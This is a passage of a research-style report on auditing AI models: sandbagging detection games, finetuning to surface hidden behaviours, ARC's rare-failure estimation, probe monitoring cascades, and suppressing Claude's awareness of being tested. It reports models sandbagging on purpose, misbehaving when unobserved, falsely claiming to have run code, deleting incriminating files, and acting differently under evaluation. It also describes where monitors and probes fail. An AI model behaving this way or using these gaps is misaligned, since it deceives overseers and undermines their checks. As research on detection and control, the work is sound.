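The difficulty depended greatly on the opponent. In a practice game where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours, using only black-box methods and raising no false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent at Anthropic identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared both benign ones. Those saboteurs had not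 been trained to conceal their behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence that auditors could catch models that hide their sabotage.

White-box access would have helped the blue team if it had trusted its probes. They gave consistently high readings across many tests for the sandbagging model that the team cleared. But the team couldn't establish whether the probes were detecting deception or something else, and they also responded to double negatives from a benign model. The probes didn't work at all on the second sandbagging model. The tool-to-agent gap therefore affects people as well as AI agents, although the team had good reasons to be cautious.

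After the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, the researchers tried other white-box methods. Sparse autoencoders revealed some suspicious features in the sandbagging models, including ones about programming errors. But the strongest feature in the original Llama model, which wasn't sandbagging, was about refusing unethical requests, even though the tests contained none. A team that didn't know which models were sandbagging could easily have accused that one instead.

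### Using a little training to find out what a model can do

The most effective method in the second phase was to train the suspect model repeatedly on one example of a stronger model solving a test problem, which didn't require interpreting the internals. This was often enough to bring out an ability the model already had. A single example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tests where they were holding back, though the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time before it could train that model on the right task.

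This training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It raised a benign model's score on a hard science test by ten percentage points, because that model had some unused ability too. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, and the size of the gain may not match how much ability was hidden. One sandbagging model improved by about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, although sandbagging had lowered its score by only about 13.

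Whether this is a problem depends on what the auditor wants to know. A regulator checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack can train every model briefly and use the higher of its scores before and after training. False alarms are harmless here because the regulator doesn't have to decide which models were sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution for now. It still doesn't establish whether a model is trying to deceive its developers.

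The precaution also needs a correct example of the task. Training the more selective sandbagging model on other tests barely changed its hacking score, so an auditor would need an example for each kind of task. Correct examples may not exist for open-ended work such as original research. Both models had also learned to sandbag directly from examples. A model that underperforms to further its own goals might resist such training, or perform well during it and underperform again afterwards.

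Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use brief training to look for bad behaviour instead of hidden ability. They train a model on examples of the behaviour they suspect, but allow only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situation should need less change to show it everywhere. They compare the result with training all the trainable weights:

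*R* = score after training a share *p* of the weights / score after training all of them.

If *p* is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, every model does. The useful range was usually 3 to 25 per cent.

In one experiment, researchers made five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five similar models that never did. They couldn't tell the two groups apart using ten black-box attacks, with 100 replies to each. But after they trained 5 per cent of each model's weights, all five models with a hidden flaw showed it more strongly than their counterparts, even though the training examples never mentioned the missing review. An auditor who suspected the right behaviour could therefore have found it without guessing what triggered it, whereas testers who see only a model's outputs often have to guess.

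The method also worked on flaws that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely reports that it has run code, but an earlier study needed a large automated search to find prompts that made it do so. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false reports and zero for the other two behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several exchanges. Training 15 to 25 per cent of the weights was enough to bring this out in Gemma, but not in two models of similar size that don't have the tendency. These results avoid the usual objection to model organisms, though they cover flaws in only two models.

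Brief training falls between the two kinds of access. It changes the weights, but nobody has to read or understand them, and a developer could offer it as an online service without handing the model over. It also takes many runs. For each of seven AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues tried seven values of *p* with five random starting points, on both the suspect model and a clean one, which makes 70 short training runs for one suspected behaviour. The auditor also has to think of the behaviour first. Training examples on a related subject were enough for the AuditBench models, but the researchers had picked the models that showed their flaws most clearly, and they haven't yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

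## When does reading the internals cost less than running more tests?

The auditors in these games were looking for flaws that usually appeared once someone asked the right question. Rarer failures cost more to find by testing, but the cost of reading a model's internals doesn't have to rise in the same way. Reading them should therefore be cheaper when a failure is rare enough, if anyone can do it at all. It can also save money when a company wants to check every conversation its model has, because the model has already computed its activations and the usual alternative is to pay for a second model to read the text.

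### Multiplying three small probabilities

ARC has built its research programme around rare failures. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of the plan, gives a simple example of the possible saving. A program called a catastrophe detector reads a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million. Somebody who has studied the model and the detector knows that the three conditions are independent, so the chance of an alarm is

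10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

This estimate takes about 3 million runs, with a million to measure each condition. A tester who could only wait for the alarm would need about 10¹⁸ runs. At $1 a run, the estimate would cost about $3 million, compared with about $10¹⁸ for waiting.

Three million runs give only a rough answer, because an event with a one-in-a-million chance per run has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a million runs. Estimating each probability to within about 10 per cent would take roughly 100 million runs per condition, or 300 million in total, which is still billions of times fewer than waiting for the alarm would take.

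The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose the model misbehaves once in 10 million runs, and this makes all three conditions true together. The real chance of an alarm is then at least 10⁻⁷, or 100 billion times the estimate, and 3 million runs would probably not include any such case. Testing for these joint failures would use up the saving, as with Knight and Leveson's program versions, so the evidence for independence has to come from how the model works.

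### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is about algorithms that estimate a network's average output. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophe. The algorithm receives the network's weights, an explanation of its structure and a tolerance ε. When ε is smaller, the algorithm must be more accurate but may take more time.

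A tester who runs a network *M* on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The principle states that for every kind of network there is a "mechanistic" estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation, that together do at least as well:

running time ≤ O(Time(*M*)/ε²)

mean squared error ≤ ε² · Var(*M*).

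Time(*M*) is the time for one run, and the O means the time limit holds up to a constant factor. If ε is 0.01, the estimator is allowed about as much time as 10,000 runs take. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its variance is 1/4, so the typical error must be at most half a percentage point.

An estimator that only matched sampling would be useless for rare failures. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance and the budget allows a million runs, the formula permits a typical error of about 3 in 100 million. That is 30 times the failure's probability, so an estimator that always answered "zero" would meet the standard. ARC expects much better results on trained networks because they have a lot of structure to exploit. The principle is limited to matching sampling because some networks have parts with no structure.

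ARC illustrates this with a function that takes 100 bits but uses only the first ten. Those ten bits have 1,024 possible settings, and the function happens to return 1 for 49 per cent of them. A tester needs about 10,000 random runs to distinguish 49 per cent from 50. An estimator that uses information about which bits matter can check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer. But if it has time to check only 512, it does only slightly better than sampling, because the results for those settings don't help predict the rest.

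The explanation could contain the average output, and the estimator could just copy it. ARC closes this loophole by giving the network an additional input, called the context, and choosing it at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator has to do well on average over all contexts, and a short explanation can't hold a separate answer for each.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

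Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a function's average output is 0, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator accounts only for the 100 tested inputs, so if the inputs have *n* bits, its estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero when *n* is large. If the function does always return 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, but the estimator can't output 1 until it has that explanation.

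A mechanistic estimator may not generalise from sampled inputs without a reason. This rule is useful for a model that may behave well only when tested, though it seems perverse for an ordinary function. Under the rule, the estimator can't treat a clean test record as evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* extends the rule to the model's parts. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not extrapolate that pattern to other inputs. It may still choose at random which inputs to examine closely.

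The estimate still depends on which inputs the tester chooses. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that checks whether it is 2032 yet and misbehaves if it is. A black-box tester would have to forge documents from 2032 convincing enough to fool the model. With a good estimator, the tester would have the much easier task of describing a range of documents, with the president's name and other details filled in at random, of which a tiny fraction would be convincing. If three neurons each checked one detail, the estimator might work out how often all three would respond together without ever finding such a document. But if no document in the range would convince the model, the estimate would be correct without showing how the model would behave in 2032.

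### The explanation has to be findable

A short explanation of how a model works helps only if someone can find it. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, an investigator with full access to the finished model could learn no more than a black-box tester.

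The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes building the explanation during training. In one version of the principle, an explaining algorithm follows the training run and adds to the explanation as structure forms in the weights. The algorithm is allowed to take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the developer would pay for the equivalent of two training runs. ARC considers this 100 per cent "alignment tax" small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. An outside evaluator who received only the finished weights could not build the explanation this way, however long they studied them.

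The explanation might be as long as the list of weights and as hard for a person to read. That doesn't matter for the estimate, because ARC intends the explanation to be used by an algorithm, but it does matter for a safety case. In ARC's main version, the estimator uses the explanation without checking it. A version with checkable explanations would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which is 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and ARC doesn't expect that much computation to be feasible. A regulator would therefore need some other assurance that the developer ran the explaining algorithm honestly.

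### Networks with random weights

ARC began with untrained networks, whose weights are random numbers and so contain no learned structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and usually sets negative results to zero. The task is to find the average of each output when the network's inputs are random numbers from a bell curve.

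For a single neuron, a formula gives the average output immediately. If the sum entering the neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron sets negative values to zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

Wu and colleagues carry this kind of calculation through the whole network with a method called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The simplest are the means, followed by the variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method works as follows:

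1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Calculate how multiplying by the layer's weights changes them.
3. Approximate how setting negative values to zero changes them.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the means at the end.

When the method keeps cumulants up to order *K*, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the width *n*, the number of neurons in each layer, grows. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error ε, their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². On a network 1,000 neurons wide, their method would be 1,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers networks that use smooth polynomial functions instead of ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but the experiments used ReLU networks.

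With layers 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, it fell behind sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well on running time because it spends most of that time on minor operations that nobody has optimised.

The advantage was larger for rare events. In one experiment, the researchers estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold. Their computing budget was equivalent to 5,695 ordinary runs, too few to be much use for probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, the method's typical error was under 30 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 6 million runs for the same accuracy, or roughly 1,100 times the budget. The method outperformed every alternative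 they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

This is the best evidence so far that knowing a network's weights can greatly reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of rare events. However, the event was one number crossing a threshold, and the inputs came from a distribution with an exact formula. Neither condition holds when estimating how likely a chatbot is to help a user build a weapon.

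ARC also has estimators that compete with sampling on several purely mathematical problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers estimating the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and estimating the permanents of random matrices. None of these problems involves learned parameters, so the estimators don't need an explanation.

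### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's method was weakest on deep networks, so in 2026 the group invited others to improve on it. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* set the same task of predicting a random MLP's average outputs from its weights. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and any help from AI. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, scored entries by squared error within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, so faster computers gave no advantage.

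ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. In Phase 1, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". For Phase 2, which closed to entries in October, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

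The Phase 1 result shows that purely mechanistic methods weren't yet the best choice for deep networks, even those without any learned structure. The weights can still be useful to a sampler, which can, for example, calculate what the average activations at a middle layer should be, compare this with the sample's average and correct the final answer for the difference.

ARC also hoped to show something stronger than the matching sampling principle, that some mechanistic estimator always does at least slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/*N* after *N* runs, so adding up the errors for every *N* gives an infinite total, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator would always have a finite total. Researchers could then have told AI systems to search for estimators with that property, without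 having to define "mechanistic".

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture is very likely false. They had worked on it for about six months and were about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The property would have been an imperfect guide anyway, because it also holds for some methods that only spread their samples more evenly. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for their agenda. They regret spending about a person-year on a formal problem when they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving it. If AI takes over more of this work, people will be left to decide what the systems should look for, which is harder without a definition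 of "mechanistic".

### Networks that have learned something

The next table compares mechanistic estimates with sampling for the networks so far, including the tiny trained ones from *AlgZoo*.

| Network | Parameters | Trained? | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 2 hidden layers | 200,000 | No | About 1,000 times better |
| MLP, 4 hidden layers | 330,000 | No | 10 to 100 times better |
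| MLP, 32 layers | 2.1 million | No | Best contest entries mostly used sampling |
| Smaller of two numbers | 10 | Yes | Much better |
| Second largest of three | 32 | Yes | About equal |
| Second largest of ten | 432 | Yes | Not yet competitive |

Training matters far more than size. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of calculations gave an answer that would have taken tens of thousands of samples. For the 432-parameter network, ARC would consider even matching sampling a major research breakthrough. By late 2025, ARC had made what it called substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, but it had not solved the problem.

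Methods that relied on sampling also did better in ARC's earlier experiments on trained language models. Hilton describes models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The "catastrophe" was an arbitrary event, such as the model choosing "tree" as the most likely next token. Each method could use about as much computation as running the model 100,000 times, and the events had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The researchers found the true probabilities by running the models about a billion times.

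The best method that tried to use the model's internal structure split the last layer's activations into two parts and treated them as independent. It could then combine each part from one run with the other part from every other run, so 100,000 runs yielded 10 billion artificial examples. A sorting trick avoided computing each example separately. This is the same idea as multiplying the probabilities of ARC's three conditions, and it fails in the same way if the parts are not independent.

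The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the tests and then corrects for the change. If a word appears once in a million inputs and a tester puts it into half of the test inputs, each test with the word counts for only 1/500,000 of an ordinary one. It is hard to know which words to favour, so the researchers used the model's gradients to choose them.

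Hilton calls importance sampling a black-box method, while admitting that the label is somewhat arbitrary. Because it uses gradients, it is white-box under the definition used here. Access to the internals therefore reduced the computation needed to estimate rare events in these trained models. It helped by guiding the choice of tests, which didn't require anyone to understand what the models had learned.

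### How far this is from a frontier model

No mechanistic method can estimate how often a frontier model will fail. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step is to update the estimator after each step of training, which Hilton expects to be much harder. ARC's list of unsolved problems in *A Mike's-Eye View* includes how to recognise structure as it forms, write it down and use it. ARC has no non-trivial example of these problems that it fully understands.

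Even if the inductive step worked, two obstacles would remain. First, real users' requests don't follow a known formula, so the estimator would have to learn about them from samples. ARC thinks this is acceptable because nobody has optimised the world's requests to fool an evaluator, whereas training has optimised the model to look good. Second, someone has to define "catastrophe" precisely enough for an algorithm. A detector made from other AI models could do this, but a cleverer model might fool it, and the estimate would then measure how often the detector flags a catastrophe rather than how often one happens.

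### Probes on live traffic

Probes already make white-box methods cheap enough for everyday use, in a job that requires much less understanding. A company that wants to block dangerous requests can have a second language model read every conversation. If that model is as large as the first, it roughly doubles the computing bill. A probe uses activations that the first model has computed anyway. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *h*ᵢ by a learned weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

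score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. A score above some threshold raises a flag.

A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token. A probe that reads one layer of 4,000 activations adds about 8,000, or one for every 2 million the model already does. Even a monitor model with a hundredth of the parameters would do 20,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe. Most of the work for a probe is collecting labelled examples to train it and checking its errors, which the company does once for each version of the model.

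A probe makes more mistakes than a good monitor model on some kinds of input, so developers combine the two in a cascade. The probe checks everything and sends only doubtful cases to the dearer model. If the probe costs *a* per conversation, the monitor costs *m*, and the probe passes on a share *s*, the average cost is

*a* + *sm*.

With a nearly free probe that passes 2 per cent of conversations to the monitor, the cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as running the monitor on all of them. Suppose a company has a million conversations a day, of which ten are harmful, and its probe catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones. The probe could flag 20,000 harmless conversations without annoying many users, because the monitor clears most of them. But the cascade can't recover anything the probe misses. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations that reach it, the two together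 catch 85.5 per cent of all harmful conversations.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for blocking jailbreaks that combines linear probes with separate classifier models. Lightweight classifiers screen all the traffic and send suspicious exchanges to ones that use more computing. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing of Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Anthropic also had people attack it for more than 1,700 hours and reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on many different requests. The fortyfold reduction comes from the staged screening and the probes together, so it doesn't measure the effect of the probes alone.

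Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied probes for detecting attempts to use the model in cyberattacks. Pairing a probe with a language model gave the best accuracy at low cost, and the work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design.

Both systems look for requests and answers that a person could recognise as harmful from the text, so developers can label examples and compare the probe with a model that reads the text. If the probe catches all of about 300 representative harmful conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 per cent of such conversations. Nobody has 300 confirmed examples of a hidden intention to deceive from real use, so a probe for that would be much harder to validate, even though it would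 take no more compute to run.

Unlike testing before release, monitoring works on real conversations, so nobody has to assume that tests resemble use. It can stop some failures and count others, but it can't show in advance that the model will rarely fail. A company that can't tolerate one undetected failure still needs that advance evidence from somewhere else.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose that understanding a model well enough to support a safety claim costs *F* once, and that each test costs *c*. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate no higher than *p* by testing costs about 3*c*/*p*. Reading the internals is cheaper when *F* is less than this, which means when

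*p* < 3*c*/*F*.

If each test costs $1 and understanding the internals costs $30 million, the break-even rate is 1 in 10 million. The table gives the rate for other prices.

| Cost of understanding the model | Break-even rate at $1 a test | Break-even rate at 1 cent a test |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| $3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| $30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
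| $300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

Under ARC's plan, *F* would be about the cost of training the model again, so the bottom row would apply to a model that cost $300 million to train. Cheaper tests move the break-even point towards rarer failures, and using AI agents to do the interpretability work for less would move it back towards more common ones.

An understanding of the model's internals costs less per claim when it supports several claims. If it supports *k* claims and each needs a further *f* of analysis, *F* in the formula becomes *F*/*k* + *f*. With ten claims and $100,000 of further analysis for each, the $30 million would fall to $3.1 million per claim and the break-even rate would rise to about 1 in a million. Testers can share costs too, since a grader can check the same 3 million runs for leaked passwords and for false statements. Reuse therefore favors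 understanding the internals only when the claims would need different tests.

The formula assumes that the understanding of the internals is correct. If there is a probability *u* that it is wrong in a way that matters, the analysis can't support a bound much below *u*, just as testing can't support a bound much below the probability that the tests are flawed.

These doubts can matter more than the prices. Suppose a regulator will accept a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. By the rule of three, testing would cost $600, so under the break-even formula it isn't worth spending millions on the internals. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the model behaves differently in tests, no amount of testing can support the claim, while an analysis with only a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong could.

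## Can evidence from a model's internals be trusted?

An analysis of a model's internals can make up for doubtful tests only if it is more trustworthy than they are. Developers have had a lot of practice with one kind of analysis, in which they look for a model's internal representation of being tested, weaken it, and check whether the model starts to misbehave.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

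### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's account of how it tested the model, researchers describe an experiment that needed access to the activations. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected 14 directions in the activations that might represent being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of phrases. For example, the researchers took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario".
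2. They steered the model away from one direction at a time. At every token, they replaced the activations *h* with *h* − *cv*, where *v* is the direction and *c* the strength. If *c* is too small nothing changes, and if it is too large the model writes nonsense, so they chose it by trial and error and discarded garbled transcripts.
3. They reran the alignment tests and counted how often the model mentioned being tested and how often it misbehaved.
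4. As a control, they did the same with ten randomly chosen features of the same size.

The main test set had 100 invented situations, each giving the model an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the model worked for a company and could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window, when nobody would log the deletion.

| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, suspicion suppressed | Misbehaviour, older Sonnet 4 |
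|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the tempting situations, but only some of these suppressions increased misbehaviour. Suppressing the random features reduced the mentions by less and produced no misbehaviour. This control matters because a strong enough disturbance might have made any model behave badly.

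The earlier formula for the gap between tests and real use requires the failure rate of a model that doesn't suspect a test, and suppression gives a rough estimate of it. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the ordinary test. If it recognised all 100 situations as tests but would never suspect a test in real use, it might misbehave in up to about 9 per cent of equally tempting real situations, though few real tasks are that tempting. With only 100 prompts, nine failures are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 16 per cent, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect.

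The model normally refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the directions, it deleted them. So an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may have influenced the original refusal. However, the altered model also stopped discussing whether the deletion was right, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have impaired its reasoning.

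Another possible explanation is that a direction mixes "this is a test" with "behave well", so that removing one removes some of the other. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because neither the phrases nor the features' labels refer to good or bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out. The result could also occur without a scheming model, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles.

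The researchers also tested whether the features' activity without steering predicted which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model contained misbehaviour. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, it predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Steering a feature can therefore change behaviour even if the feature explains little of the ordinary variation, and an evaluator who saw only the steering result would probably overestimate the feature's importance.

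That earlier version was also more sensitive to suppression, and under suppression it sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that some of the improvement during training came from recognising tests and some was independent of it. Researchers can use suppression to separate these two parts, which they can't do with an ordinary score.

A related method needs the scores that two versions of a model give to each possible next token, but no interpretation of the activations:

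amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score).

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to 1 exaggerates whatever changed between the versions. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the amplified model was quicker to mention being tested and did so more often. In one scenario, it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not. An outside evaluator could run this check with grey-box access to both models.

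### Later models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and several later models. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reported "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour for Opus 4.6. Thezvi agreed that awareness of tests was not yet distorting the results much, but expected future versions to recognise tests more reliably and mention it less. Suppression would then become more useful, because counting a model's remarks about being tested would miss more of its awareness.

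According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the April 2026 experiment on Claude Mythos Preview made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The longer audits of Sonnet 4.5 had shown a similar pattern. With its suspicion suppressed, that model followed harmful orders more readily but did not start to pursue aims of its own. In one audit, it kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villages. These results are mildly reassuring about hidden goals, but less so about whether the models will help people who make harmful requests.

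By June 2026 Anthropic had reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Suspicion of being tested affected a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts, but this figure is harder to use than the result for Sonnet 4.5 because it doesn't measure how the behaviour changed. Developers want what cheema calls "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. Anthropic also asks for this in its constitution for Claude, its statement of how the model should behave. Suppressing the belief that it is being tested would not change such a model's behaviour.

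Suppressing a model's suspicion that a scenario is artificial might improve its behaviour rather than worsen it. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts a 2026 finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that the company's Gemini model did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It behaved less ethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest. A developer who averaged over all scenarios could therefore see no change from suppression, because large improvements in some had cancelled out large declines in others. It would be better to suppress "someone is judging my conduct" and "this is a game" separately.

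Anyone who can write a prompt can run the reverse experiment and make a model suspect that it is being tested, as peralice did by adding a line about a benchmark. This costs almost nothing beyond the test runs. But a tester can't easily remove suspicion with a prompt, since telling a model that the situation is real may make it more suspicious.

### What a probe learns from

A probe is supposed to reveal something that the outputs don't, such as whether a model is lying. Training one requires correctly labeled examples, and the labels usually come from the model's inputs or outputs, so this kind of white-box evidence depends on black-box evidence. For example, a developer can instruct the model to lie and label the result "lie", or ask people to judge transcripts.

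The dependence does the most harm in cases where a probe would be most useful. Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 transcripts as honest, but ten contain a lie that nobody noticed. A perfect probe would flag those ten, but the developer would record them as false alarms. Raising the threshold until these false alarms disappeared would improve the probe's score but make it miss all ten lies. The blue team in the sandbagging game faced the same difficulty with its probes.

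A thermometer calibrated at known temperatures can be trusted at unknown ones because physics explains why its readings stay accurate. No comparable theory shows that a lie a model tells on instruction looks the same inside the network as one it tells without being asked.

Barez and colleagues discuss ways to test what a probe has learned. In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. They then calculate

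selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

A probe that is right 95 per cent of the time on the real task and 90 per cent of the time on the arbitrary one has a selectivity of only five percentage points. Most of its success may come from the probe's own ability to memorise, which is one reason researchers prefer simple probes.

A selective probe may still detect information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by removing the information from the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, much as Anthropic did with the suspicion of being tested. The evidence that a representation matters is still a change in the outputs. The method isn't circular, because the researchers chose the intervention by looking inside and could have been wrong about its effect. But a representation that has no effect on any test they have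 run is very hard to interpret.

### When a search finds nothing

Investigators who find a feature for some hidden goal, and show that suppressing it changes the model's behaviour, have good evidence that something is wrong. Finding no such feature is much less informative. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden goal before the search, and *r* the probability that the search would find the goal if there were one. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after finding nothing is

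*p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *pr*).

| Chance that the search would find a real goal | Suspicion left, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

Nobody knows *r* for a frontier model, but researchers can estimate it by planting flaws. Suppose a set of tools found all 14 of the behaviours planted in AuditBench. Even if those 14 were a random sample of the flaws that matter, the tools could miss up to 19 per cent of such flaws, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would need the tools to find all of about 300 different planted behaviours, and they would have to confirm from each model's outputs that the planting had worked.

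A search can also miss a goal because the tool covers only part of the computation and the goal lies elsewhere. Barez and colleagues list another failure, called absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might respond to most lies but not to false claims of having run some code, because a separate feature responds to those. An auditor watching only the "deception" feature would miss these claims.

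### Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a disappointing comparison of detectors that use a model's activations to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike the training examples. The team had hoped that sparse autoencoder features, being closer to human concepts, would make detectors that worked better on unfamiliar inputs.

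An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features did well on requests similar to those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations did worse than the probe on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost information that mattered for the task. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

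Researchers kept using autoencoders. Six months later Anthropic used autoencoder features in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, and by Claude Opus 4.7 it was routinely using them to monitor for a preset list of concepts that included deception, reward hacking and distress. Google deployed ordinary probes with Gemini. Barez and colleagues now distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges a method by how well it performs on tasks that stand in for real safety problems, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to explain the network completely.

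These choices are compatible because the two tools suit different tasks. Someone who can label examples of harmful requests should train a linear probe, which is simpler and, on DeepMind's evidence, works better. A sparse autoencoder is more useful to someone who doesn't know what to label. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers found four of the features by looking for those that had become more active on alignment tests during training, and "fake or suspicious content" was one of the most influential. They did not have to trust that label, because they could suppress the feature and observe the effect.

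The negative results are evidence against using autoencoder features to detect a known danger, but much weaker evidence against using them to suggest hypotheses. They also weaken any safety case that assumes a list of features covers everything a model represents.

### Triggers that nobody can find

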